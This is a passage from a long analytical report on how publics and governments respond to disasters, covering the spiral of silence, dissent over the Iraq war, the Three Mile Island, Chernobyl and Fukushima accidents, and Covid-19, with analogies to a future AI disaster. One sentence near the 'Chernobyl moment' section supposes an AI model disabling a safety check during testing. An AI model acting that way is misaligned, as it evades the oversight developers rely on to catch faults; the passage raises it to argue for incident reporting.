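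The effect was no weaker online than offline. It was largest, at 0.34, when people talked to family, friends or neighbours about an issue that affected their own lives. In the same imaginary study, that would mean 67 per cent against 33 per cent. It is easier to risk offending the strangers in Noelle-Neumann's train question, because one never has to see them again. After an AI disaster, the people close to it might therefore feel the strongest pressure to stay silent. A nurse whose hospital had lost patients to a faulty AI system might find it easier to defend the technology to a reporter from another city than to colleagues at lunch.

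Most of these studies also measured opinion only once, but a spiral of silence develops over time. Matthes, in *Observing the „spiral“ in the spiral of silence*, surveyed the same people about unemployment three times and found that changes in the perceived climate of opinion were related to changes in how much they spoke. This supports the theory, but unemployment is a slow-moving issue, and nobody has run a comparable study during a sudden disaster.

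The spiral of silence probably explains only a small part of why opposition to the Iraq war seemed weak. It fits politicians especially badly, because Democratic senators had pollsters to tell them what voters thought, and many were worried about losing an election rather than about being alone in their views.

### How one early voice can matter

A small average effect can hide large differences between groups. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed why in 1978 with a model in which each person acts only after a certain number of others have, a number called that person's threshold. The economist Timur Kuran, who later wrote about availability cascades with Sunstein, applied similar reasoning to people who hide their political opinions.

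The table shows three versions of a hypothetical group of ten engineers at a power company after a deadly blackout. The government blames foreign hackers. All ten engineers privately think the company's own AI control system failed, but each will say so only after a certain number of colleagues have.

| Thresholds of the ten engineers | How many speak |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 9, 9 | 0 |
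| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 9, 9 | 7 |
| 0, 1, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 9, 9 | 2 |

In the top row, everyone is waiting for someone else, so nobody speaks. In the middle row, one engineer is willing to go first, perhaps because she has a copy of the system's log. A colleague who needed one example then joins her, a third who needed two joins them, and so on until seven have spoken. The eighth engineer needs eight others to speak first and stays silent. In the bottom row, the engineer who needed two examples now needs three, so only two people speak.

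All ten engineers have the same private opinion in every row, and no more than two thresholds differ between any two rows. Yet an outsider would see a united workforce in the top row, a revolt in the middle row and two isolated eccentrics in the bottom row. A survey of average willingness to speak would show little difference between the groups.

The model assumes that everyone hears everyone else and that all voices count equally, but a chief engineer would persuade more people than a trainee. It also assumes that the doubters' shared view is correct. If the hackers really had caused the blackout, the same process could spread a false story just as quickly.

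Whether people speak out depends as much on hearing others do so as on courage, so poor coverage of dissenters can add to the number who stay silent. If the first engineer speaks only to a small technical newsletter that her colleagues never read, the second does not join her. Bennett and colleagues make the related point that government insiders may be reluctant to come forward unless the press is already running critical stories.

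### What kept dissent alive

High rank protected critics of the war more than it helped them spread their arguments. Byrd had been a senator since 1959 and was in little danger of losing his seat, but he could not make the Senate debate the war. Former officials struggled to stay in the news. Paul O'Neill, who had been Bush's treasury secretary, said in 2004 that the administration had discussed overthrowing Saddam from its earliest cabinet meetings. Richard Clarke, a former security adviser, also accused the administration of pressing for a war it had already chosen. Bennett and colleagues observe that such critics stayed in the news mainly while promoting their books. They no longer had press briefings or hearings that would give reporters a reason to return to the story.

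Strong evidence was not enough to get critics heard either. In 2005 a British newspaper published the minutes of a secret prewar meeting, according to which "facts were being fixed around the policy". Many American journalists treated the document as old news or as a story about a British election. When John Conyers, a Democrat in the House, held a hearing on it, the *Washington Post* called it a trip to "the land of make-believe", since his party was in the minority and could not act on the findings. The Knight Ridder reporters had evidence and an employer that kept publishing them, but they had no powerful allies to take up their findings.

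Critics could also suffer for presenting evidence. After the retired diplomat Joseph Wilson wrote that the government's claim about Iraqi uranium purchases was unfounded, officials leaked that his wife, Valerie Plame, worked undercover for the Central Intelligence Agency. Bennett and colleagues describe the leak as White House retaliation.

The 33 scholars had less to lose. Many had secure university posts, and signing together made it harder to dismiss any one of them as a crank. They did not stop the war, but in 2015 all the surviving signatories joined other scholars in another advertisement, *The Iran Nuclear Agreement Is in America's National Interest*, and began by reminding readers of their 2002 warning. Barack Obama was a little-known state senator when he spoke against the invasion. He later used that stand against Hillary Clinton, who had voted to authorise the invasion, in the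 contest for the 2008 Democratic nomination.

After an AI disaster, these advantages would probably be split among different people. An engineer at the company might have the logs but be bound by a confidentiality agreement. A professor could write for a newspaper without having seen the logs, and a senator could call a hearing without knowing what to ask for. Careful dissent would be more likely to be heard if these people already knew and trusted one another, because few of them would have time in the first week to find out whom to call.

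## Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima: accidents that changed a technology's course

Unlike the terrorist attacks on New York, Madrid and London, the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island in the United States (1979), Chernobyl in the Soviet Union (1986) and Fukushima Daiichi in Japan (2011) were unintentional. People had to decide whether to blame the operators, the regulators or the technology itself. Writers on AI often cite these accidents as proof that one disaster can hold back a promising technology for decades. Researchers disagree about how much the accidents slowed nuclear power, and some of the reforms that followed made it safer without closing any plants.

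### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a cooling fault at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania became a partial meltdown because a valve stuck open and the operators did not realise they were losing water. About half the reactor core had melted by the time engineers found the open valve (Csereklyei, 2013, *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy*). The steel vessel around the core held. According to *The effect of TMI on the electric grid* (Poberejsky and Gex, 2024), people in the area received less radiation on average than they would get from two days of natural background. The largest off-site dose was roughly that of two mammograms, and later studies found no effect on cancer or infant deaths.

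About 140,000 people left their homes after the Three Mile Island accident, according to The Option Space, a newsletter on AI policy. Officials had contradicted one another, and the nuclear regulator issued an evacuation order based on a false report of the radiation level, then withdrew it. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a reactor accident and a cover-up, had opened 12 days before the accident.

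President Jimmy Carter, who had worked on naval reactors, toured the plant on 1 April. He reportedly told his staff that the accident was minor but would not say so in public because he feared the anti-nuclear wing of his party. That account is anecdotal, but Carter's public position did change quickly. In March he was still calling for faster licensing of nuclear plants, and in April he said the country should use nuclear power only "as a last resort". Rosalyn Yalow, a Nobel laureate in medicine, was blunter, complaining that scientists were wasting money on studies of radiation doses too small to matter.

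Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny, and its report led the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to reform operator training, emergency planning and control room design. In December 1979 the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants and shows companies how their results compare with their competitors'. An earlier failure showed why such a body was needed. Eighteen months before the accident, the same kind of valve had failed at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Engineers there had asked for a warning to go to all similar plants, but the request got lost in the bureaucracy.

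The accident also affected politics in Sweden, which held a referendum on nuclear power in 1980. Its politicians then promised to close every reactor by 2010. The political scientist Daniel Nohrstedt, whose work Csereklyei summarises, concluded that Sweden would not have held the referendum without Three Mile Island, and that party leaders called it mainly to serve short-term political interests. The government later let companies load fuel into new plants. When Chernobyl spread fallout over Sweden six years after the referendum, ministers resisted intense public pressure to speed up the closures.

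### Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986 operators at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, broke several safety rules while running a badly planned test on a badly designed reactor. In this type of reactor, called the RBMK, boiling away the cooling water sped up the chain reaction, whereas in most Western reactors it slows it. The emergency control rods also had graphite ends that briefly added to the reaction as they went in. Soviet engineers had known about that flaw since 1983 but had not fixed it. Two explosions threw fuel out of the core, and the reactor had no strong containment building to hold it in because one would have doubled the cost.

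About 30 people died within three months of the Chernobyl accident. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) cites a World Health Organization estimate of about 9,000 further deaths from cancer, which other experts dispute. The authorities relocated more than 300,000 people, about a third of them in the first weeks.

Soviet officials told local residents nothing about the Chernobyl accident for 36 hours. On 28 April, workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden detected high radiation, and the Soviet government admitted the accident only after the Swedes pressed for an answer. It gave a full account in August, at a meeting with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

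Within five months of the Chernobyl explosion, governments had agreed two binding conventions. One requires a country to warn others promptly of an accident that could spread radiation across borders, and the other sets out how countries will help each other. The Option Space attributes the speed largely to the IAEA, which already included the Soviet Union and employed staff who could draft treaties. The modest terms must have helped too, because neither convention closed a reactor or set a safety standard, so no government had to give up much.

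Other changes dealt with the causes of the accident. Soviet engineers gave the remaining RBMK reactors faster shutdown systems and more neutron-absorbing material. Plant operators from both sides of the Cold War founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators, modelled on INPO, to inspect one another's plants.

Some people outside the Soviet Union took comfort that their reactors differed from Chernobyl's. Common Dreams' *Ten years after Fukushima experts examine lessons learned and forgotten* (2021) argues that the Western industry used an "us and them" story to hide weaknesses in its own safety practices. Capital & Main's *Eating Blinky* describes reporting by Evan Osnos that Japanese officials became less careful after Chernobyl while insisting more firmly that their plants were safe.

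### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9 earthquake off Japan sent a tsunami about 14 metres high over the Fukushima Daiichi plant, whose sea defences could stop a wave of 5.7 metres. Water flooded the diesel generators in the basements, the cooling failed and three reactors melted down. The Onagawa plant was closer to the epicentre but stood behind a 14.7-metre wall and shut down safely. Japanese engineers had worried during construction that Fukushima's generators were too low, but the operator, TEPCO, kept to the American designer's plans. An independent Japanese commission called the accident "a profoundly manmade disaster".

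The earthquake and tsunami killed almost 20,000 people. The radiation killed nobody in the first months, and AI Impacts cites an estimate of 130 eventual cancer deaths. More than 150,000 people had to leave their homes (Nuttall 2021, *Why the Fukushima disaster signalled the end of Big Nuclear*). More than a thousand, most of them elderly, died from the strain of the evacuation.

Japan gradually shut down all its reactors, which had supplied more than a quarter of its electricity. Germany had decided in 2000 to give up nuclear power, but in 2010 Chancellor Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives. Three days after the tsunami, her government suspended the extensions. It soon took 8 of the country's 17 reactors off the grid, and within three months it promised to close the rest by 2022. The last three shut in April 2023. International rules changed much less than they had after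 Chernobyl, and the IAEA's members agreed only to a non-binding action plan.

### Did the accidents cut construction by 72 and 90 per cent?

A 2025 Just Security article, *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment*, reports that Three Mile Island was associated with a 72 per cent decline in reactor construction worldwide, and that countries were more than 90 per cent less likely to build nuclear plants after Chernobyl than before. The figures probably come from the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann. In *Nuclear Inertia* (2011), he described a database of every nuclear power plant built between 1965 and 2000 and of nearly 75 accidents. A companion paper, *Splitting Atoms*, covers 123 countries.

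Fuhrmann used a logit model, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. Here the outcome is whether a country builds a nuclear plant. In simplified form, the model is

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + bX + cT

where p is the probability of building, X stands for things such as wealth and dependence on imported energy, and T is 0 before an accident and 1 afterwards. If c is negative, building became less likely. A country with a 5 per cent chance of building before Three Mile Island would, after a 72 per cent fall, have a chance of 1.4 per cent. That is a statement about how likely countries were to build, so Just Security's "decline in nuclear reactor construction" does not quite follow from it. A country that starts ten reactors can count the same as a country that starts one.

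More seriously, T can pick up the effects of anything else that changed at about the same time. American interest rates peaked at around 20 per cent between 1979 and 1981, which was ruinous for companies that had to borrow for years before selling any electricity. Fuhrmann allowed for wealth, energy security and production capacity, but a worldwide rise in the cost of borrowing could still look like an effect of the accident.

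Other researchers have asked the question differently and found smaller effects.

| Study | Countries and years | What the researchers measured | Three Mile Island | Chernobyl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuhrmann | 123, 1965–2000 | Whether a country built a plant | Large fall | Larger fall |
| Csereklyei | 31, 1965–2009 | Capacity on which work began each year | Fall in the US, no effect worldwide | Large fall |
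| Brutschin and colleagues | 79, 1950–2018 | When a country connected its first large reactor | Minor role | Minor role |

Csereklyei let each accident's effect last for a different time in each country, choosing the best fit from 30,504 combinations. Even with this flexibility, Three Mile Island showed no worldwide effect. For Chernobyl she found a coefficient of −0.82 on a logarithmic scale, which means a fall in new capacity of about 56 per cent (1 − e^−0.82). She instead reads it as 82 per cent more new capacity had the accident not happened. The fall is 42 per cent in the version that allows for a general downward trend. These percentages are rough, since most countries started no new capacity in most years.

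Brutschin, Cherp and Jewell (*Failing the formative phase*, 2021) looked only at countries getting their first reactor. They conclude that by the early 1990s no country without nuclear power still had both fast-growing demand for electricity and the means to build a plant. Their study does not show whether accidents stopped countries that already had reactors from building more.

### What had already gone wrong in America

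American utilities placed their last order for a new reactor of that era in 1978, the year before Three Mile Island, and later cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. About 40 per cent of all cancellations came before 1979, as Koomey and Hultman (2011) show in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause...?*

Slowing demand was the main reason. Until the early 1970s Americans used about 7 per cent more electricity each year, and utilities planned for that to continue. After the 1973 oil crisis, growth fell to around 3 per cent. Utilities normally aim for 15 to 20 per cent more capacity than they need at peak times, but from 1975 to 1984 they had 30 to 41 per cent more. Costs were also climbing, partly because companies had begun building some reactors with as little as 10 per cent of the design finished. Regulation had been tightening for a decade too. *Splitting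 the Uranium Triangle* (Benson, 2022) dates the sharp rise in the regulatory burden to about 1970.

Poberejsky and Gex disagree, pointing out that companies abandoned 32 half-built reactors between 1980 and 1984, compared with 3 before the Three Mile Island accident. They also built a "synthetic" United States, a weighted mix of other countries whose nuclear programmes had grown in a similar way before 1979, and found that the real one ended up with about 200 fewer reactors. Their largest claim is that without the accident, nuclear power would now supply 94 per cent of American electricity and 2.3 million people would not have died early from air pollution. To reach these figures, they also have to assume that reactors would have become three times as powerful if the accident had not held back research.

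The abandoned reactors are good evidence that Three Mile Island made things worse for plants already under construction, since stricter rules required expensive changes to half-finished buildings. But utilities with too much capacity and loans at 20 per cent also had good financial reasons to abandon reactors. The synthetic comparison can't separate these causes, because other countries did not have the same glut of power stations. New orders had stopped before the accident, so it could at most have prevented them from recovering.

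### The price of retreat

Closing a working reactor does harm if people burn coal instead. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) used hourly power plant data and a machine-learning model to estimate how each German plant would have run if the reactors had stayed open. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. The researchers then estimated people's exposure to the extra pollution and the resulting deaths, which an earlier version of the study put at about 1,100 a year. The published version puts the total cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, as Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024) report in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, and most of that comes from the deaths.

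In Japan, the reaction to the Fukushima accident did harm by raising electricity prices. Ford (2019) wrote in the *Financial Times* that angry demonstrations put pressure on a nervous government, which closed the whole nuclear industry as a precaution. Utilities had to buy imported fuel, and prices rose by as much as 38 per cent in regions that had relied heavily on nuclear power. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) compared regions with large and small price rises. Where prices rose more, people used less electricity, and more of them died in very cold weather. The researchers estimated 1,280 extra deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 cities that held 28 per cent of the population. That is about ten times the estimated cancer deaths from the accident, but much closer to the number of deaths caused by the evacuation. Some people may have turned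 off their heaters because the government was urging them to save electricity, not because of the price.

Makarin and colleagues estimate that 318 million years of life were lost worldwide because countries built fewer reactors after Chernobyl. They warn against taking the number literally. The American share, 141 million years, looks especially doubtful because American utilities had stopped ordering reactors eight years before Chernobyl.

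Their evidence on lobbying is more useful. It shows that competitors of nuclear power helped turn real public fear into votes against it. After Chernobyl, fossil-fuel companies gave more money to members of Congress, and recipients became more likely to vote against nuclear power. Newspapers with more fossil-fuel advertising printed more anti-nuclear articles. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by miners' unions began to speak against nuclear energy much more often than their colleagues, but did not speak more about other safety issues.

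### Four replies

Some supporters of the closures answer these estimates by pointing to nuclear waste, which stays radioactive for thousands of years and which few countries have permanently buried. That is a good argument against building more reactors, but a weaker one for closing a reactor early, because the country already has to store the waste from the reactor's first decades and a few more years add only a little.

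Others say that official estimates of accident risk are far too low, and the historical record supports them. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) starts from a standard figure of one large release of radiation per 100,000 reactor-years. At that rate, the expected number of such releases by 2012 was about 0.1. The actual number was two or four, depending on whether Fukushima's three meltdowns count as one release or three.

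A rough calculation shows how much this matters for Germany. Three releases in about 12,500 reactor-years is roughly one per 4,200 reactor-years, or one about every 520 years for eight reactors. At that rate, spending €3 billion a year to prevent a release would be worthwhile if the accident cost more than about €1.6 trillion. At the official rate, it would have to cost more than €37 trillion. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) puts spending on clean-up and compensation after Chernobyl at nearly a trillion dollars. Even on the pessimistic figures, the German closures probably cost more than they saved, though the gap is much narrower than the official risk estimates imply. The case against the closures is stronger still because the historical record includes a Soviet reactor of a type Germany never used commercially.

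A third reply is that wind and solar power have become cheaper than new reactors. Davis (2011), in *Prospects for Nuclear Power*, thought the outlook for new plants was dim even before Fukushima because they cost so much to build. The cost estimate for two reactors in Georgia later rose from $14 billion to $23 billion. But in 2011 Germany was closing reactors it had already paid for. If it had kept them running, its new wind and solar farms could have replaced coal instead.

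The last reply is that a democracy may refuse a risk even if experts think it small. The psychologist Paul Slovic found that people see nuclear power as dreadful and poorly understood, and worry about harm that they cannot control and that could affect later generations. People also care about abandoned towns and contaminated farmland, which a death count leaves out. This is a serious reason, and a government that ignored it would lose trust it needed for other things. But people can consent properly only if they know what they are choosing instead. Many Germans thought wind turbines would replace the reactors, and the people across the border who breathed more coal smoke had no say in the decision.

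### Whom Germany and France listened to

German nuclear experts did speak up in 2011. In May the Reactor Safety Commission, which advises the federal government on technical questions, reported that German reactors were better protected against flooding and power cuts than Fukushima's. It also found that some of the oldest had little protection against aircraft crashes. Its findings gave no technical reason to close all 17 German reactors.

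Merkel had meanwhile appointed a second body, the Ethics Commission for a Safe Energy Supply. Its 17 members included bishops, politicians, a risk sociologist and the head of a chemical company, but no nuclear engineer. It recommended giving up nuclear power within ten years. Merkel, who trained as a physicist, told parliament that Fukushima had changed her mind because it happened in a country as technically advanced as Japan. Parliament approved the closures by 513 votes to 79, and many who voted no wanted a faster exit.

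The engineers had an official role and published their answer, so this was not a spiral of silence. The government put the decisive question, whether Germans should live with a small chance of losing a city, to other people. Engineers had no special authority on that question, though they could say how likely a flood was to disable a pump. The timing is harder to defend, because the government had suspended the extensions before either commission met and long before anyone had established what happened at Fukushima.

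Politics partly explains the hurry. Sixteen days after the tsunami, Baden-Württemberg held an election. The Greens, who had opposed nuclear power since their founding, doubled their share of the vote to 24 per cent and took over a state that Merkel's party had governed for almost 58 years. Fukushima was not the only cause, as the Greens had already been gaining from a dispute over a railway station in Stuttgart. Still, the election is a clear example of a disaster helping the people who had warned about it.

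France reacted differently to the same accident. It got about three-quarters of its electricity from reactors, and a state-controlled company ran them. The French regulator inspected every plant and concluded that they could keep running if the company added flood-proof emergency power, protected control rooms and a rapid-response team. In France, critics who wanted closures struggled to be heard. François Hollande won the presidency in 2012 after promising to cut nuclear power's share of electricity to half by 2025, but later governments postponed the target and then dropped it.

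Each government gave most weight to the experts whose advice it could most easily follow. Germany had a large anti-nuclear movement and a phase-out plan from 2000 that it could revive. France had neither, and it could not generate enough electricity without nuclear power.

### Safer or only rarer

The reforms that made nuclear power safer each responded to a particular failure. Someone had lost a warning about a valve, so INPO began collecting and passing on such warnings. Chernobyl's control rods had made a bad situation worse, so engineers changed the rods. The Soviet Union had hidden the accident from its neighbours, so governments created a legal duty to warn neighbouring countries. Poberejsky and Gex note that American reactors produced about 60 per cent of their maximum output until 1985 and about 90 per cent by 2000. Better management probably explains much of the increase, and a plant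 that seldom breaks down unexpectedly is usually safer too.

The closures, by contrast, applied to nuclear plants whatever their age or location. Germany closed reactors in Bavaria, where a tsunami was impossible, and closed its newest reactors along with its oldest. Building fewer reactors could also make the remaining ones more dangerous. Makarin and colleagues found that democracies kept old plants running past their planned retirement dates after Chernobyl, and that such plants were more likely to have accidents.

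Japan's shutdown falls somewhere in between. Its regulator had been too close to the industry, and nobody could be sure in 2011 which other plants had weak sea walls, so stopping the reactors to check them was reasonable. Japan replaced the regulator in 2012, and the first reactors restarted under new rules in 2015. The deaths that Neidell and colleagues estimated came from how long the checks took and the lack of help with heating bills, so the government could have avoided some of the harm while still inspecting the reactors.

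Reforms can also weaken over time. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Why Is the US So Anxious to Unlearn the Lessons of the Chernobyl Disaster?* criticizes the American government for now speeding up the licensing of new reactors and reducing oversight of old ones. The title presents the old rules as lessons, but supporters of faster licensing would call many of them an overreaction.

### The "Chernobyl moment" argument about AI

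Just Security argues that one large AI disaster could turn the public against the technology, bring in heavy regulation and let China overtake the United States. It therefore recommends that the government test advanced models, collect incident reports and agree on response plans with companies, while keeping regulation light. The argument is meant to persuade people who care more about progress than safety, on the grounds that carelessness would set back progress too.

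Nuclear history supports its advice on incident reports best. Before each of the three accidents, someone knew about the weakness, but that knowledge did not reach the people who could have acted on it. An AI developer that sees its model disable a safety check in testing is in the same position as the engineers at Davis-Besse. If its rivals use similar training methods, they need to hear about it.

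The history of nuclear power gives less support to the claim that a disaster would stop AI. The American nuclear industry was already in trouble before Three Mile Island, because costs had risen and demand was growing much more slowly than utilities had planned for. If businesses still want AI and it keeps getting cheaper, a disaster would be less likely to stop it. Countries that already depended on reactors tended to keep them, as France did, and a country whose hospitals and banks ran on AI might find it just as hard to switch off.

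AI is also much harder to withdraw than a reactor. Germany could close a power station for good, but anyone with a copy of a freely downloadable model can keep using it after a ban. A flaw in a popular AI model could appear in thousands of companies on the same day, whereas Chernobyl's design flaws affected one type of reactor in one group of countries.

Some people would worry more about a worse disaster than about a slowdown. If more advanced AI could do far greater damage than the first disaster, halting its development might do more good than harm. We can't use the estimates from Germany and Japan to decide that, because closing a reactor doesn't prevent anything worse than a reactor accident. But they do show that someone should work out what people would use instead and who would profit. After an AI disaster, a rival developer could take the coal companies' role, selling a different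 kind of model and having a bill ready to ban its competitor's.

The most vulnerable part of the AI industry may be the data centres where companies train new models. Like reactors, they cost billions, take years to build and depend on lenders and local permission. A frightened public could block new data centres while people kept using existing models. After Chernobyl, democracies built few new reactors and ran their old ones for longer. Blocking data centres would repeat that pattern if the new models would have been safer.

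## Covid-19: early unity, scientific dissent and little prevention

By most estimates, the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima killed thousands of people, and they changed energy policy in several countries for decades. Covid-19 caused about 14.9 million deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone, according to the World Health Organization (WHO), yet governments have spent little on preventing the next pandemic. Nobody has established how the virus first infected people, so there is no agreement on whom to blame. In many countries the public rallied behind their leaders at the start of the pandemic, although a spreading disease is much less sharply focused than the events Mueller had in mind.

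### The rallies of spring 2020

*The rise of COVID-19 cases is associated with support for world leaders* (Yam, Jackson and colleagues, 2020) analysed 1,411,200 approval ratings of 11 leaders from the first 120 days of 2020. Support for a leader rose as confirmed cases in their country rose. Leaders outside the United States gained 14 points on average and American state governors gained 15 to 20, according to UNC-Chapel Hill (2020). Governors who tested more people or slowed the spread of the virus gained no more than other governors. The rallies were weaker in states with a history of natural disasters, perhaps because people there were used to emergencies.

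This suggests that people will support whoever is in charge when a threat appears. But governments were also bringing in emergency measures as cases rose, and people may have been rewarding those. Bol, Giani and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of COVID‐19 lockdowns on political support*, tried to separate the two explanations. They had a survey under way in 15 Western European countries in March 2020, and seven of those countries began a national lockdown before it ended. The researchers compared people who answered just before their country's lockdown with people who answered just after. In simplified form, their model was

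support = a + b × lockdown + c × deaths + d × days

where lockdown is 0 before the measure took effect and 1 afterwards, deaths is the official count so far, and days is the time since the survey began. The lockdown raised the share of people intending to vote for the leader's party by about 4 points. Trust in government and satisfaction with democracy rose by about 3 per cent of the scale, while people's left–right views did not change. Closing schools or workplaces had no such effect.

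If the pandemic itself had caused a rally, support should also have risen with deaths or over time, but neither effect was significant. Bol and colleagues therefore think voters understood why lockdowns were necessary and rewarded the governments that ordered them. Their evidence that the lockdowns mattered is good, since they adjusted for the trend over time and tried 1,000 sets of random lockdown dates, which almost never produced an effect. Their explanation is less certain. The official death count is a poor measure of fear, because pictures from Italian hospitals could frighten people in countries with few deaths. A lockdown also signals that the danger is serious and gives patriots an action to support, which Hetherington and Nelson thought a rally needed.

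Kritzinger, Foucault and colleagues (2021), in *‘Rally round the flag’*, surveyed the same people repeatedly in Austria and France. On a scale from 0 to 1, Austrians' average trust in their government rose from just under 0.5 in January to 0.7 in late March, then fell steadily over the next three months. Austrians who saw a greater danger to health trusted the government more, whichever party they supported. As their fear faded, opposition voters lost trust fastest. In France, trust started at about 0.3 and changed much less, and people who saw a greater danger trusted the government no more than others did.

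Every party in the Austrian parliament backed the lockdown, whereas left-wing members of the French parliament voted against the emergency law or abstained. That is what Brody would have predicted, but the two countries differed in other ways. Austria had fewer deaths, and most Austrians thought their government's measures appropriate, while in late March 60 per cent of the French thought theirs insufficient. President Emmanuel Macron's approval rating still rose 15 points, so some people may have approved of his actions without trusting his government more than before.

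### Why Donald Trump gained so little

The table compares Trump's approval gain in Gallup (2020) polls with figures for other leaders from Good Authority's *Why Trump has received a much smaller approval bump* (2020). The figures come from different pollsters, so small differences between them mean little.

| Leader | Before | After | Rise (points) | Rise as share of non-approvers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
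| Andrew Cuomo, governor of New York | 44% | 71% | 27 | 48% |
| Giuseppe Conte, Italy | 46% | 71% | 25 | 46% |
| Angela Merkel, Germany | 68% | 79% | 11 | 34% |
| Emmanuel Macron, France | 36% | 51% | 15 | 23% |
| Donald Trump, United States | 44% | 49% | 5 | 9% |

As in the war with Iran six years later, most of the people Trump needed to win over were firm opponents. Only 7 per cent of Democrats approved of him in early March, and 13 per cent at the peak. Gallup concluded that polarisation had ended large rallies in presidential approval.

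That can't be the whole explanation, because people in Democratic-leaning states rallied around Republican governors as much as around Democratic ones. Americans of both parties were willing to rally, but most Democrats would not rally around Trump. He had played down the virus until 11 March, and he kept attacking Democratic leaders in Congress while calling for unity, which gave them little reason to hold back criticism of him.

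By mid-April Trump's approval rating had dropped to 43 per cent, according to Gallup, but a later Gallup poll put his approval among independents at 47 per cent, its highest yet. *Did the COVID-19 pandemic help or hurt Donald Trump’s political fortunes?* reports an American experiment in which reminding Democrats of the pandemic either reduced their support for Trump or made no difference. Reminding independents raised their support on some dates but not on others.

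Unity also faded in Britain. *Social Cohesion and COVID-19* summarises British Academy research which found that Britons trusted one another more and felt more united during the first wave, but that almost every measure had returned to its earlier level by September 2020. Leaders who kept their rules loose while cases rose tended to lose support.

### The laboratory theory

On 19 February 2020, 27 public health scientists published a statement in *The Lancet*, a medical journal, supporting their colleagues in China. They cited genetic studies that pointed to wildlife as the source of the virus and condemned "conspiracy theories" that it did not have a natural origin. This wording did not distinguish a biological weapon from an accident at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which studied bat coronaviruses in the city where the outbreak began. It was reasonable to consider an accident, since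 the earlier SARS virus had escaped from a Beijing laboratory in 2004.

Peter Daszak, who organised the statement, ran EcoHealth Alliance, a research group that had passed American government money to the Wuhan institute. The signatories declared no competing interests, and *The Lancet* did not publish a fuller disclosure from Daszak until June 2021.

In March 2020 five virologists published a more detailed case for a natural origin in *Nature Medicine*, known as the "Proximal Origin" paper. They argued that the virus bound well to human cells, but not in the way that a designer using existing computer models would have chosen, and that it did not derive from any virus known to be in laboratory use. This was a good argument against deliberate engineering but a weaker one against the escape of a natural virus that researchers had collected. The five nevertheless wrote that they did not believe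 any laboratory scenario was plausible. Messages that congressional investigators released in 2023 showed that some of them had taken the possibility of an accident much more seriously in early February. They said that new evidence had changed their minds, which is a respectable reason, but readers of the paper could not have known how recently they had been unsure.

Others added pressure that had little to do with evidence. The *Washington Post* called a senator's remarks about the laboratory a debunked conspiracy theory, then corrected its headline in 2021. From February to May 2021, Facebook removed posts claiming that people had made the virus. Robert Redfield, a former director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), said on television that he suspected a laboratory leak. He later told *Vanity Fair* that he had received death threats and that former friends in science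 had turned on him. Some of this hostility had an understandable motive, because Trump was talking about the "Chinese virus" and reported hate crimes against Asian Americans rose by more than 70 per cent in 2020.

The biologist Alina Chan had argued publicly since May 2020 that scientists should take the laboratory theory seriously, but she was a junior researcher. In May 2021 she and 17 other scientists published a letter in *Science* calling both theories "viable" and asking for a proper investigation. The signers included Ralph Baric, a leading coronavirus expert who had worked with the Wuhan institute, so critics could not easily dismiss the group as cranks. Twelve days later President Joe Biden ordered the intelligence agencies to report on the origin within 90 days, and Facebook dropped its ban.

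The letter probably helped, but it also came at a good time. Trump had left office, so scientists could discuss a laboratory accident without seeming to take his side. An international team that visited Wuhan early in 2021 had also called a leak "extremely unlikely" without full access to the laboratories' records, and the head of the WHO had objected that it was too soon to conclude that.

### Where the question stands in 2026

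Michael Worobey, an evolutionary biologist, signed the *Science* letter and then became one of the strongest advocates of an animal origin. In 2022 he and his colleagues mapped the homes of the earliest known patients and found that they clustered around a Wuhan market that sold live wild animals. Worobey estimated that if the virus had leaked from a laboratory, the chance of such a pattern would be 1 in 10,000, according to Michigan Public's *Animal spillover?* (2026). A 2024 study in *Cell* found genetic traces of the virus in the same part of the market as genetic traces of animals that can catch it.

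Sceptics reply that doctors in the first weeks were looking for patients with links to the market, so they would have missed cases elsewhere. Worobey's group found that patients with no known link to the market also lived near it. The sceptics' argument has difficulty explaining this, although doctors may also have searched that neighbourhood more thoroughly. Nobody has found an infected animal from the market. A figure like 1 in 10,000 depends on the list of early cases being representative, and the Chinese government controls most of the information needed to check that.

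In June 2025 the WHO's 27-member advisory group on the origins of new diseases reported that the available evidence best supported an animal origin for Covid-19. The group called the question inconclusive because China had not supplied much of the information the group had requested. Twenty-three of the original members repeated that conclusion in a *Nature* article, which the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *COVID’s origins* reproduces in part. The WHO describes the work as unfinished. Some American intelligence agencies lean towards a laboratory accident, with low or moderate confidence.

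The American government no longer presents the origin of Covid-19 as an open question. In 2025 the Trump administration replaced some official Covid-19 information websites with a page called *Lab Leak* (2025), which attacks the "Proximal Origin" paper. Many Republicans blame Anthony Fauci, who directed the government's infectious disease institute until 2022 and was its best-known adviser on the pandemic. In July 2026 Senator Rand Paul released more than 1,100 pages of what Republicans say are Fauci's diaries, described in NPR's *Rand Paul released Fauci's pandemic-era 'diary'* (2026), and called him to a hearing. Fauci refused to answer questions, citing his constitutional right not to incriminate himself, according to WPLG's *Dr. Fauci invokes Fifth Amendment in Republican-led COVID-19 Senate hearing* (2026).

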